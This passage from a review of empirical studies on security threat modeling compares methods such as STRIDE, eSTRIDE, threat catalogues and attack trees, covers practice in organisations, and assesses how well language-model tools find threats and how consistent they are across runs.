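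The consistent results from Persona non Grata therefore don't show that its users found every threat. Suppose ten types of threat apply to a system, and every Persona non Grata team reports the same three. Any two teams agree perfectly, but four teams together still find only three types. If each Security Cards team instead reports six of the ten at random, two teams agree on only about 43% of the types that either reports, but four teams together find nearly all ten. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company should not choose a method for its consistency alone.

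Teams can also agree on types of threat more easily than on specific threats. Two teams may both report tampering with the office agent when one means a changed delivery address and the other means altered standing instructions. A comparison by type would count this as full agreement, even though the teams found no threat in common.

Mead and colleagues later developed a hybrid method that starts with the broad brainstorming of Security Cards and then discards attackers who are implausible for the system. A Software Engineering Institute survey of twelve methods recommends none over the others and advises choosing according to the project's needs.

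### Threat catalogues for experts and novices

A company can give its analysts a catalogue of known threats instead of changing their method. *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 18 students, who worked in pairs, and 15 professionals from Italian air traffic management companies, who worked alone. All analysed a remotely operated control tower, from which controllers direct aircraft at a distant airport using cameras and other sensors. They used the same risk assessment method, which was new to them, and received a finished list of the assets to protect.

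One catalogue, written for air traffic management, listed 32 threats and 51 security controls (defences) in 155 pages. The other, a general catalogue from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, listed 621 threats and 1,444 controls in about 2,500 pages.

Labunets and colleagues hired independent industry experts to rate each set of results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), mainly by how specific and significant the threats were for the control tower. They did not score people by the number of threats they listed, since anyone with a catalogue can copy out entries irrelevant to the system.

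| Analysts | Catalogue | Number | Average rating, threats | Average rating, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | Air traffic | 5 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Student pairs | General | 4 | 3.08 | 3.58 |
| Professionals with security knowledge | Either | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Professionals with security knowledge | None | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Professionals without security knowledge | Either | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

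Among professionals who knew about security, those with a catalogue did markedly better than those without (p = 0.02 for threats and 0.03 for controls). The students all had a catalogue, and which one they used made no significant difference. Professionals without security knowledge scored low even with a catalogue, and the researchers could not establish whether they matched security specialists working without one. A catalogue seems to help people who can already judge which entries apply. This fits Scandariato and colleagues' impression that a long list of entries had overwhelmed their students.

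This evidence is weak, though. The result for security specialists comes from nine people, so one or two unusually good analysts could account for much of it. The study also made eighteen such comparisons. Four were significant at the 0.05 threshold, and about one would be expected to be even if catalogues made no difference.

Labunets and colleagues describe cases where one assessor gave a rating of "bad" and another "fair" as slight disagreements, because the written comments were similar. On the scale they used, those ratings are two points apart, more than the 1.32-point difference between specialists with and without a catalogue. The assessors also expected more of professionals than of students, so the two groups' ratings are not comparable.

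Partly because of doubts about expert judgment, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) proposes checking threat models against applications with deliberate, known flaws.

People's opinions of the catalogues did not reliably match their results. Students considered the air traffic catalogue significantly more useful but did not find significantly better threats with it. Security specialists who had a catalogue got much better results than those who had none, but rated their approach no more useful (3.64 against 3.77 out of 5).

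A shared catalogue might also make analysts' lists more similar, since they would choose from the same entries and use the same words. Labunets and colleagues did not test this. Their ratings measure the quality of each list, and two lists can both be excellent but overlap very little.

### Whether diagrams help people judge threats

After analysts list possible threats, someone has to decide which are real. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat*, Mbaka and Tuma describe a pilot experiment on this step with 41 master's students. The students read about two common tasks: updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. For each task, they saw five realistic threats and five that the researchers had made up.

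The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group had a DFD, one could ask GPT-3.5 Turbo (a language model that is now long outdated), one had both, and one had neither. The last column of the table below shows the number of real threats that students accepted plus the number of fabricated threats they rejected. Guessing would give 10.

| Material | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Fabricated threats accepted, of 10 | Correct judgments, of 20 |
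|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| DFD | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with the language model accepted more threats, both real and false, and all of them took the model's first answer. Students with both aids did barely better than guessing, but counting only the real threats they accepted would have made them appear to do better than students with no aids.

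The two groups with a DFD accepted fewer real threats than the two without. The researchers called this no major difference, but the p-value was 0.048, just below their threshold of 0.05. The result suggests that the diagram made students slightly worse, but with about ten people in each group and several outcomes compared, it is better treated as a reason to run a larger experiment.

Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, ran an experiment with 98 students in two countries. The students judged real and fabricated threats using a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, and some also had a data flow diagram (DFD). The DFD had no significant effect on their judgments, although students rated DFDs as more useful when they also had a sequence diagram. In a 2025 talk,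 Mbaka described performance with and without the DFD as statistically equivalent. This is a stronger result than finding no significant difference, because it means the data could rule out a large effect.

Mbaka also reported on the follow-up to the pilot, in which having some additional material was no better than having none.

These results apply to judging threats that someone else has already described. Each threat description in the pilot named the affected component and stated an assumption about the attacker, so it already gave much of the information a DFD could have added. An analyst who has to find threats may still need the diagram to notice a data flow or data store. Giving a company's reviewers a DFD is unlikely to make them much better at rejecting false threats when they already have a good description of the system.

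### How far analysts' attack trees agree

No published experiment appears to directly measure how many attacks different analysts' trees have in common. Such an experiment would first have to account for trees that contain the same attacks arranged in different branches. For example, one analyst might divide the theft of customer records into bribery, break-in and prompt injection, while another starts by dividing it into attacks with and without inside help.

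The fair way to compare two attack trees is by their complete attacks, meaning the sets of steps that are enough to reach the root. The office agent's tree has four. If a second analyst finds three of these, misses the stolen mailbox and adds the theft of a backup disk, the two analysts share three of the five attacks they found between them, an agreement of 0.6.

*A Manual for Attack Trees* (Sonderen, 2019) comes closest to such a test. Sonderen wrote a manual for dividing a tree into layers, from the goal through sub-goals and types of attack down to individual steps, and tried it on 34 people who knew the places they were analysing. In the first round, 12 people had 20 minutes to draw a tree for stealing a new fridge from the kitchen of a university water sports complex. Half used the full manual, and half used a basic version that explained only what an attack tree is.

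People with the full manual drew trees with about twice as many nodes as people with the basic manual. But the quality of the trees varied widely among people with the same instructions. Some with the basic manual produced clear, well-structured trees, and some with the full manual ignored its structure altogether. Sonderen asked participants about their fields of work, but their answers did not explain the difference.

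Sonderen then revised the manual, removing an example that participants said had restricted their creativity and adding a guiding question for each layer. In the second round, 22 people each drew one tree with the basic manual and then another with the full one. The second trees had 61% more nodes on average, and reviewers preferred them in 96 of 124 votes. Trees drawn with the revised manual also varied less than those drawn before the revision.

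The larger trees are not firm evidence of more attacks. Following the full manual means adding layers of sub-goals and attack types, which increases the number of nodes even when the attacks stay the same. Everyone in the second round also used the full manual after the basic one, when they had already spent time on the same problem. Sonderen argued that the order hardly mattered because the full manual begins with the same material as the basic one, but people could still have reused attacks they had already thought of.

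Sonderen observed that the trees looked less varied, but did not count the attacks that different people had in common. The second round also used several cases, including a server in a student house and laptops in an office, so many of the trees did not share a goal. Better instructions probably make attack trees more alike in form, but it is still unknown whether they lead different people to the same attacks.

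For STRIDE, the published recall figures at least allow a rough estimate. Suppose two teams independently find a share r each of the same reference list. They then share r² of the list and together cover 2r − r², so that

agreement on correct threats = r² / (2r − r²) = r / (2 − r)

Wrong threats lower the agreement further. If precision is p and the teams never make the same mistake, agreement on everything they report is r / (2/p − r). Applied to the average scores in the earlier experiments, the formulas give:

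| Experiment | Recall | Precision | Estimated agreement, correct threats | Estimated agreement, all reported threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven teams | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 2018, per element | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 2018, per interaction | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Real agreement could be well above or below these estimates. Two Leuven teams with average recall could have found entirely different threats or exactly the same ones. Some overlap is certain only at the per-element figure of 0.62, because two teams that each find 62% of a list must have at least 24% of it in common.

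Variation in difficulty raises agreement, because different teams tend to find the same easy threats. With the mix of half easy and half hard threats from the earlier pooling example, the Leuven teams' estimated agreement on correct threats rises from 0.22 to 0.38. Differences between the teams' diagrams or assumptions lower agreement, because each team is in effect analysing a slightly different system.

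## Studies of threat modeling in organisations

Practitioners usually threat model a system they know well, with little time and incomplete documentation. Field studies capture these conditions, which student experiments can only imitate. But most field studies lack a reference list of threats and a comparison group to show what would have happened without threat modeling. Two case studies at vehicle companies come closest to filling these gaps, because two teams at each company analysed the same system and the researchers compared their lists.

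### STRIDE and eSTRIDE at two vehicle companies

STRIDE teams rate threats only after listing them, so they spend time on many that they later discard as unimportant. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared STRIDE per element with eSTRIDE, a variant that puts the rating first. An eSTRIDE analysis has four steps:

1. The team draws a DFD and marks the assets (the things worth protecting), where each asset starts and ends up, and which defences it assumes are already in place.
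2. It rates how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each asset matter.
3. It follows every asset with at least one high rating along its whole path and skips the rest of the diagram.
4. On that path, it considers only the threat types that endanger a highly rated property.

Suppose the office agent's company gives a high rating only to the confidentiality of its customer records. The team follows the records from the store through the agent to the customer, looking for information disclosure. It also considers spoofing and elevation of privilege, which can endanger any security property, so it still covers prompt injection. But it excludes a flood of e-mail that stops the agent from working, without discussing it.

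The first company makes trucks and buses and has more than 100,000 employees. Its teams analysed a system that lets drivers and technicians update a truck's software through a phone app. Six of the seven participants had security training or considered themselves experts, though five had never taken part in a threat analysis session. After three hours of training, each team had two three-hour sessions.

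In the 2021 version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues added a smaller company that develops and tests self-driving technology. Its two teams of three had little security background but knew their system well. In sessions of about five hours, they analysed a platform for testing driving software with simulated sensor data.

| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Self-driving company, STRIDE | Self-driving company, eSTRIDE |
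|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 | 52 | 46 |
| Correct | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Too thinly described to judge | 15 | 0 | Counted as wrong | Counted as wrong |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Correct and high priority | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Working time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Correct threats per person-hour | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

At the truck maker, the STRIDE team documented twice as many threats as the eSTRIDE team, but the researchers could confirm one fewer. For its other 15 entries, the STRIDE team gave neither a realistic attack nor a specific weakness. One entry noted only that the phone could be hacked, whereas the eSTRIDE team described what data an attacker could collect from the app and how they could use it. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early, so lack of time doesn't explain the thin descriptions.

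The 2019 article excluded these 15 entries from the calculation, which gave the STRIDE team a precision of 1.0. The 2021 article counted them as wrong, which lowered the precision of the same list to 0.44 (12/27).

Duplicates had a similar effect at the self-driving company, where they made up 18 of the 26 wrong entries. The 2018 student experiment had left duplicates out. If the company's duplicates were also left out, the STRIDE team's precision would rise from 0.77 to 0.87 and the eSTRIDE team's from 0.70 to 0.94. Both teams would then be well above the students' 0.60, possibly because the company's developers were analysing their own system.

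The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the other teams at both companies, but did not find them any sooner. The repeated result is encouraging, but each company had only one team per method, so having a better team would have produced the same difference. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team also had an extra member. Several of the researchers had designed eSTRIDE, and they set the priorities used in the comparison, checking unclear cases with company staff.

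eSTRIDE also depends on the team's initial ratings. The STRIDE teams rated their own threats at the end, and the researchers agreed with 73% of these ratings at the truck maker but only 32% at the self-driving company. Beginners who misjudge assets as badly as these developers misjudged threats could steer an eSTRIDE analysis away from the parts of the system that matter most.

### How far the teams agreed

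The two teams at the truck maker found 19 different correct threats between them, 6 of which both teams found, an agreement of 0.32. At the self-driving company, both teams found 14 of the 58 threats, an agreement of 0.24. Both figures are within the range of 0.22 to 0.45 estimated earlier for student teams. Two teams using the same method might have agreed more, since eSTRIDE deliberately skips part of the system.

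Some of the disagreement was about whether an attack was feasible. The truck maker's STRIDE team reported six correct threats that the eSTRIDE team did not. The eSTRIDE team had skipped three of them through its shortcuts and had discussed the other three but rejected them as infeasible. The STRIDE team also missed five threats, four of them high priority, because it saw no weakness or attack. For one of these, it wrote "Repudiation is not a problem."

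Neither case study had a reference list of threats, but each team's list can serve as a rough one for the other team. If the teams worked independently, one team's recall is roughly the share of the other team's correct threats that it also found.

| Company | Team being scored | All correct threats | High-priority threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck maker | STRIDE | 6/13 = 0.46 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Truck maker | eSTRIDE | 6/12 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
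| Self-driving company | STRIDE | 14/32 = 0.44 | 4/15 = 0.27 |
| Self-driving company | eSTRIDE | 14/40 = 0.35 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The estimates for all threats are close to the students' average recall of 0.36 to 0.62. They are probably too high for the STRIDE teams, because both teams tend to find the easy threats and neither list contains the threats that both missed. eSTRIDE deliberately omits some threats, which lowers the estimate for the teams that used it. Still, these results don't suggest that practitioners find nearly all the threats in their own systems.

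The last column shows how serious the missed threats were, which the student experiments did not establish. At the self-driving company, the STRIDE team missed 18 threats on the other team's list, and 11 of them were high priority.

Security training may affect which threats people find more than how many. High-priority threats made up 48% of the correct entries at the truck maker and 29% at the self-driving company. The threats found at the truck maker were also spread more evenly over the six STRIDE types. The developers at the self-driving company concentrated on tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, as students do, and reported no threats under elevation of privilege, the type that includes prompt injection. But the companies analysed different systems in sessions of different lengths, so expertise is only one possible explanation.

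The developers also found correct threats faster, partly because they spent little time discussing whether attacks were feasible. At the truck maker, such discussions sometimes stalled the analysis. Teams at both companies lost time arguing over terms, especially over how spoofing differs from tampering and repudiation.

### When an analysis counts as finished

Everyday practice is looser than these case studies, which followed a set procedure with researchers present. In 2022 and 2023, Verreydt and colleagues interviewed thirteen specialists from seven large Dutch organisations in finance, transport, energy, shipping and the public sector. Most used STRIDE, which one called "very easy to explain", but not necessarily with the table that matches threat types to elements. Typically, someone from the security team gives a short introduction, the developers draw the system on a whiteboard or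 as a DFD, and the group talks through what could go wrong.

The student experiments comparing STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction therefore tested procedures that these organisations seldom follow exactly. The students also had better documentation than the Dutch teams, who often found theirs missing or out of date and spent the start of a session reconstructing the system's design.

The organisations generally had no strict criteria for when an analysis was finished. Sessions usually ended when nobody could think of new threats or when the group had covered every element. Whether a group runs out of ideas too early depends on who takes part. Most of the Leuven students seemed unaware of how many threats they had missed, and the truck maker's STRIDE team stopped early with only half of the high-priority threats that its colleagues found. A team that covers every element can still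 miss a threat in one of them.

One interviewee thought that development teams could do threat modeling themselves after seeing it once, except for a "last 5%" that only security experts notice. Nobody at their organisation had measured this. The evidence from the vehicle companies and the student experiments suggests that teams miss far more than 5%, though the estimate could still be right for that organisation.

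Few interviewees tried to check the quality of a finished threat model. Interviewees mainly valued the process itself, which makes developers more aware of security, and several found it hard to show that threat modeling works. One called its value "an article of faith". Another suggested checking whether penetration testers find weaknesses that are missing from the threat model. This would be a practical way to detect missed threats, but it would not reveal those that the testers also missed.

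Finding a threat did not guarantee that anyone fixed it. Except for some severe problems, development teams decided on follow-up according to their own priorities, and penetration tests often found threats that a team had already identified but not resolved. Teams also rarely updated a threat model after the first session. Security staff were busy with a backlog of high-risk applications already in use, where design flaws are hardest to fix.

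The findings may even be too favourable. The Dutch government's cyber security centre sponsored the study and supplied the contacts. Most of the interviewees were advocates of threat modeling, and none came from an organisation that had tried it and given up. The interviews ended in February 2023, before agentic systems were widely used.

Repeating the analysis is especially hard for agile teams, which change their software in short cycles. Bernsmed, Cruzes and colleagues (2022), in *Adopting threat modelling in agile software development projects*, combined four studies:

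- observations and documents from five teams in one organisation
- interviews with eight people from four organisations
- a survey of 45 students at two universities
- interviews with seven teams in a single organisation, along with their documents

*Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects* (Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues, 2018) identified 21 challenges in five agile projects at one company. A later publication with three of the same authors concluded that threat modeling is challenging to carry out in agile teams. Both include five teams at one organisation, so they may draw on some of the same data.

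If the office agent's developers give it a new tool every two weeks, an analysis from the spring may miss much of what the agent can do by autumn. One of the Dutch interviewees said STRIDE was cumbersome in a short development cycle, and another said the time needed rises steeply as data flows are added.

### Assumptions that remove threats

Analysts can also shorten a threat list by making assumptions. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 written assumptions in 96 threat models of one system, a service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. The analysts used assumptions for many purposes, but mostly to exclude threats from further analysis.

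In this study, which was not done in the field, master's students produced 91 of the 96 threat models and security experts produced the other five. The analysts all worked on paper for two and a half hours with the same data flow diagram, and considered only four of the six STRIDE threat types. The students documented 602 assumptions and 630 threats, nearly one assumption per threat.

Van Landuyt and Joosen give the example of a user who denies having taken an action. One analyst may decide that system logs solve the problem, which assumes the logs are accurate and nobody can alter them. Another may drop the threat, which assumes users are trustworthy or have no reason to lie. Either assumption could be wrong, and attackers often succeed by violating such assumptions.

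For the office agent, an analyst who assumes that staff never paste text from strangers into their tasks will leave out prompt injection through flow 3. Unless the analyst writes the assumption down, readers can't tell whether the analyst ruled the threat out or never thought of it.

Tuma and colleagues report that the truck maker's STRIDE team also agreed on some assumptions without documenting them. Both teams at the company used assumptions to justify real threats as well as to cut the analysis short, so making fewer assumptions would not necessarily help. Documenting them would at least let someone recheck them when the system changes. Van Landuyt and Joosen also argue that a DFD alone is too narrow a basis for the analysis, and that analysts should model attackers and trust explicitly.

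### Threat modeling and later attacks in New York

Agreement and expert marking cannot show whether the threats on a list ever materialise. To check this, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018, *The Battle for New York*) taught threat modeling in 2017 to 25 of the 67 employees at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. None of the 25 had used it before. The researchers examined security logs and reports 120 days later.

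The employees learned Center of Gravity, a method adapted from military planning. The analyst picks the asset that an objective most depends on, then works out what that asset must be able to do, what it needs to do it, and how each of those needs could go unmet. The analyst then identifies threats that could cause those failures and plans defenses against them. Threats include accidents and poorly trained users as well as attackers.

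After an hour of class, each participant applied the method to their own job, taking 37 minutes on average. Together they proposed 147 defensive measures. Participants reported that 36% of these were already sufficiently in place, 31% would improve existing defences and 33% were new.

Two leaders of the organisation judged the results together. They considered 24 of the 25 plans likely to address the threats identified (eight of them only "somewhat likely") and found 16 detailed enough to carry out immediately. The researchers included one fictitious entry as a check, and both leaders rejected it. But the leaders were judging their own staff, and because they rated together, we can't tell how far they would have agreed separately.

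Cyber Command put many of the proposals into practice, and the researchers could measure the effects of three:

- Participants had recommended a second login step in addition to a password. It stopped attempts to take over five privileged accounts.
- They had pointed to machines that nobody was monitoring. Staff installed 1,331 new sensors, which detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical.
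- One participant had proposed paying outside researchers to look for flaws. A 24-hour trial uncovered three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server.

These results show that the participants identified real weaknesses and that the organisation acted on what it found, unlike many of the Dutch teams.

The follow-up could confirm threats that the participants had identified but could not reveal any they had missed, because the logs came only from defences the participants had proposed. The study therefore measures something closer to precision than to recall. The Dutch interviewees' best success story, a ransomware attack they believed threat modeling had prevented, has the same limitation.

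It is also uncertain how much of the benefit came from threat modeling, because there was no comparison group and a second login step is standard advice that a consultant or an ordinary security review might have given. Stevens and colleagues reply that Cyber Command had been following the applicable standards and still lacked these defences. This supports doing some structured review, but it doesn't show that this method is better than another, or better than giving 25 employees two hours to think about what could go wrong. A stronger follow-up would have collected every security incident in those 120 days, including those found by other means, and counted how many the participants had anticipated.

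## Tests of language models as threat analysts

The results from the vehicle companies come from one team per method. Repeating the analysis with the same people would have added little, because they would have remembered their first list. A language model keeps no memory between runs, so a researcher can give it the same description fifty times and compare the lists.

### How STRIDE-GPT produces a threat list

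STRIDE-GPT is an open-source program by Matthew Adams, who explained it in SE Radio's *Matthew Adams on AI Threat Modeling and Stride GPT* (2024). It sends instructions and a system description to a language model that the user chooses. According to PyPI's *STRIDE GPT* page (PyPI is the public index of Python software), an analysis of the office agent would go roughly like this:

1. The user describes the system in writing or uploads a diagram.
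2. The program looks in the description for known patterns, such as tool use or several agents working together.
3. The language model drafts a DFD. The user corrects it, perhaps by adding a missing flow from the staff member to the agent, and confirms it.
4. The program puts the confirmed diagram into its next prompts, and the model writes a list of threats and an attack tree.
5. The model suggests defences, writes test cases and rates each threat with DREAD, a scheme that scores damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.

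According to PyPI, the 2026 command-line version has two modes. The quick mode produces a threat model from a written description in a single request. The other mode reads the system's code. One model plans the work, agents inspect each subsystem with tools, and a final pass combines the results. The agents can also open reference cards on threats specific to language models and agents.

An analyst using STRIDE per element would work through the office agent's 31 pairs one at a time. The quick mode has no such sequence, so the model can skip a pair without leaving a visible gap. The user's corrections in step 3 also add variation, since two users may confirm different diagrams. A fair test of the model has to keep the diagram fixed.

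### What repeated runs can measure

A language model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same input can produce different lists of threats. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely words.

Suppose a model analyses the office agent many times. It reports threats 1, 3 and 4 in every run, threats 2 and 5 in half the runs, and threat 6, the prompt injection, in none. The average run finds four of the six threats, a recall of 0.67. If the runs are independent, five pooled runs find 3 + 2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 4.94 threats on average, a recall of 0.82. More runs can't raise recall above 5/6, or 0.83, because the model never reports threat 6. It takes repeated runs to show whether the model missed a threat by chance or would always miss it.

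Repeating an analysis with a language model also costs little. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 100 system designs for about $500. It ran each of four prompt set-ups three times, which comes to about 7,200 analyses at 7 cents each. By comparison, a Leuven student team needed 25 person-hours for one analysis.

### Sorting known threats into STRIDE types

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, tested how well language models classify threats, which is a narrower skill than eliciting them. They took six threats to 5G mobile networks from their own earlier research and had five models assign each threat to one or more STRIDE types. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Sonar, all since replaced. They used four prompting techniques, with or without worked examples and with or without internet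 search.

The test pairs each of six threats with each of six types, which gives 36 yes-or-no judgments. Average accuracy rose from 63% with neither aid to 71% with both, and the best model averaged 72% over the four techniques. But only 14 of the 36 reference labels are yes, so a model that always answered no would have scored 61%.

Another measure, F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

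A model that always answered yes would have a precision of 14/36, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.56. The five models averaged an F1 of 0.52 without examples or internet search.

Some of the models' errors are debatable. Every model classified a threat in which an attacker impersonates part of the network as spoofing, but the reference labels list only information disclosure. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy think the models took the viewpoint of the impersonated component rather than the phone user, and they acknowledge that their labels may not be the only valid ones. More seriously, the models often overlooked what an attack could lead to. They recognised eavesdropping as information disclosure but mostly missed that an attacker could replay the captured traffic, which adds spoofing and tampering.

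One of the worked examples was also almost identical to a test threat and had the same labels. All five models classified that threat perfectly when they had the examples but no internet search.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight small open models on the same six threats, some further trained on telecommunications or security texts. That training did not consistently improve performance. The best of 52 configurations reached an F1 of 0.69, after a deduction for unusable answers, and only eight configurations beat the 0.56 that always answering yes would score. The models have at most 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models.

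### Finding threats in whole systems

Munshi and colleagues tested language models on a task closer to real threat modeling. They used 100 designs for systems on Amazon's cloud, each with a threat model by two security engineers, and gave the language models the code that sets up each system. The table shows the percentage of the engineers' threats that each language model captured when given no worked examples, under STRIDE, the OWASP Top 10 (a list of common web application risks) and ATT&CK (a detailed catalogue of attackers' techniques).

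| Model | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57 | 39 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 42 | 17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 70 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94 | 70 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 82 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 86 | 46 |

The STRIDE scores are far higher than the students' recall of 0.36 to 0.62, but they probably measure something easier. A long list of threats to a cloud system is likely to include all six STRIDE types. ATT&CK has hundreds of techniques, and on that finer scale even the best model captured less than half.

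*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) reported less favourable results. It compared 56 threat models, which six tools produced for two applications that identify people by biometric data, with four human reference lists representing novices and experts. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but performance was low, and the tools were particularly poor at finding the threats that experts had found. The choice of prompt affected the results about as much as the choice of language model.

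The most recent of these comparisons, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, checked threats against known flaws instead of expert lists. It tested ThreMoLIA, by then a working tool running on GPT-5, against Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of two deliberately flawed applications, the cloud system AzureGoat and the banking application VulnBank. An expert judged which known flaws each tool's threats covered.

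| Application and tool | Flaws covered |
|---|---|
| AzureGoat, Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| AzureGoat, ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| VulnBank, Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 |
| VulnBank, ThreMoLIA with the diagram only | 46 of 63 |
| VulnBank, ThreMoLIA with some documentation | 54 of 63 |
| VulnBank, ThreMoLIA with more documentation | 52 of 63 |
| VulnBank, last two ThreMoLIA results merged | 58 of 63 |

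VulnBank has an AI customer support feature with ten known flaws. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, and ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered them all. This is good evidence that a language model with up-to-date threat catalogues can find threats that an older rule-based tool misses.

The score is weaker evidence that the list is good overall, because it measures recall but not precision. ThreMoLIA's developers ran the comparison themselves and do not report hiding from the expert which tool produced each threat. No human team analysed the same applications, so the results don't show whether ThreMoLIA outperforms people. GPT-5 has since been replaced, and current models may well do better.

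A convincing style can hide a poor analysis. On his blog Shostack + Friends, Shostack examined a threat model that the website Tom's Hardware published in 2026 to illustrate what a new language model could do. He called it bad, but "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". He objected partly to its method, because it started from assets and attackers instead of his four questions, but a threat model with a flawed starting point can still list the right threats.

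### Variation between runs, models and wordings

Researchers have hardly measured how much the threat lists from two runs of the same tool overlap. Munshi and colleagues ran each task three times at temperature 0, which makes output nearly repeatable, and published standard errors of about 0.5 to 4 percentage points for the STRIDE scores. These errors appear to combine differences between runs with differences between the 100 designs, and they apply to average recall, not the overlap between lists.

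Pourhanifeh and colleagues repeated their sorting task ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and kept a STRIDE type if it appeared in at least half of the runs. The smallest models often switched between types, while the 8-billion-parameter models were more consistent. This rule makes sense for sorting but could be harmful when eliciting threats, because it would discard a real threat that appeared in only four of the ten runs. Pooling the results of all the runs would keep that threat but would also keep more mistakes.

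Evidence from related tasks is mixed on how consistent models are across repeated runs. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection (2026)*, no model gave the same results in all three identical searches for flaws in web plugins. Gemini came close, but some others' results resembled a coin flip. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence (2025)* reports smaller variation. When models extracted facts from threat reports, the confidence intervals for their scores over repeated runs were at most 0.02 wide. When they had to generate information, the widest interval was 0.06, with recall between 0.19 and 0.25.

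On VulnBank, ThreMoLIA's two configurations with documentation covered 54 and 52 flaws, and 58 together. They therefore had 48 in common, which gives a rough estimate of agreement of 48/58 = 0.83. The two teams at each vehicle company agreed on only 0.24 to 0.32 of their correct threats. But each ThreMoLIA result already combined three runs, which hides variation between runs, and high recall guarantees a large overlap.

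One configuration missed 9 of the 63 flaws and the other missed 11. If these misses had been independent, the two configurations would have shared about 9 × 11 / 63 = 1.6 misses, but they shared 5. More runs of the same model may therefore find fewer new flaws than the simple pooling formula predicts. Giving the runs different roles might help. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) found that discussion among several model-based agents could improve the accuracy and completeness of a list of privacy threats.

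At least one study has directly measured agreement between different models, also on privacy threats. *PriMod4AI*, by Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (February 2026), compared threats from GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 for a face recognition system and a self-driving car. The models agreed on whether a threat was present in 78% and 72% of cases. The reported kappas of 0.75 and 0.69 are too high for these percentages, since two raters who agree on 78% of yes-or-no judgments can have a kappa of at most about 0.58. The higher figures may come from averaging or an error.

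Savaliya and colleagues also matched threats loosely. They merged two threat names if shared words made up at least 20% of the distinct words across both. By this rule, "unauthorized data access" and "data retention" would count as the same threat because they share one of four words. Some of the agreement could be due to such merging.

Pourhanifeh and colleagues observed that small changes in phrasing, spacing or line breaks could alter a model's answers. They measured one such effect by removing the formatting markers that a model expects around each message. Without these markers, and with no worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters assigned 27 STRIDE labels to the six threats instead of 12. Recall rose from 0.50 to 0.71 and precision fell from 0.58 to 0.37, although the instructions and threats were the same.

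Munshi and colleagues also found that adding material to the prompt changed scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku's STRIDE score fell from 57% to 20% when the prompt included three worked examples and a coded diagram, while the same additions raised GPT-4o's from 61% to 84%. Neither experiment tested how much scores vary when two people describe the same system in their own words, which is the variation a company would encounter.

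Jedrzejewski and colleagues planned to add checks to ThreMoLIA that use metamorphic relations, which specify how a change in the input should affect the output. For example, renaming the office agent should leave its threats unchanged, and removing its access to customer records should remove the threats that depend on that access. Such checks can expose unstable results without a reference list of threats.

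### Reference lists seen in training

A model may score well because its training data contained the answers. This is a serious possibility for AzureGoat and VulnBank, whose code is public. The researchers renamed both applications before giving them to GPT-5, but a model could still recognise a distinctive design. The 5G labels were also public, and half of the prompting techniques allowed internet search, but the low 5G scores suggest that the models gained little from this.

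Munshi and colleagues excluded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their test because it had helped to create the designs and code. They kept two other Claude models, neither of which performed best. Their dataset is now public, however, so later models may have been trained on it. The safest remedy is to test models on a private system, using a reference list that experts wrote after the model's training ended. An easier one is to remove a component from a public application and check whether the model still reports the threats that depended on that component.

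### Scoring by a second model

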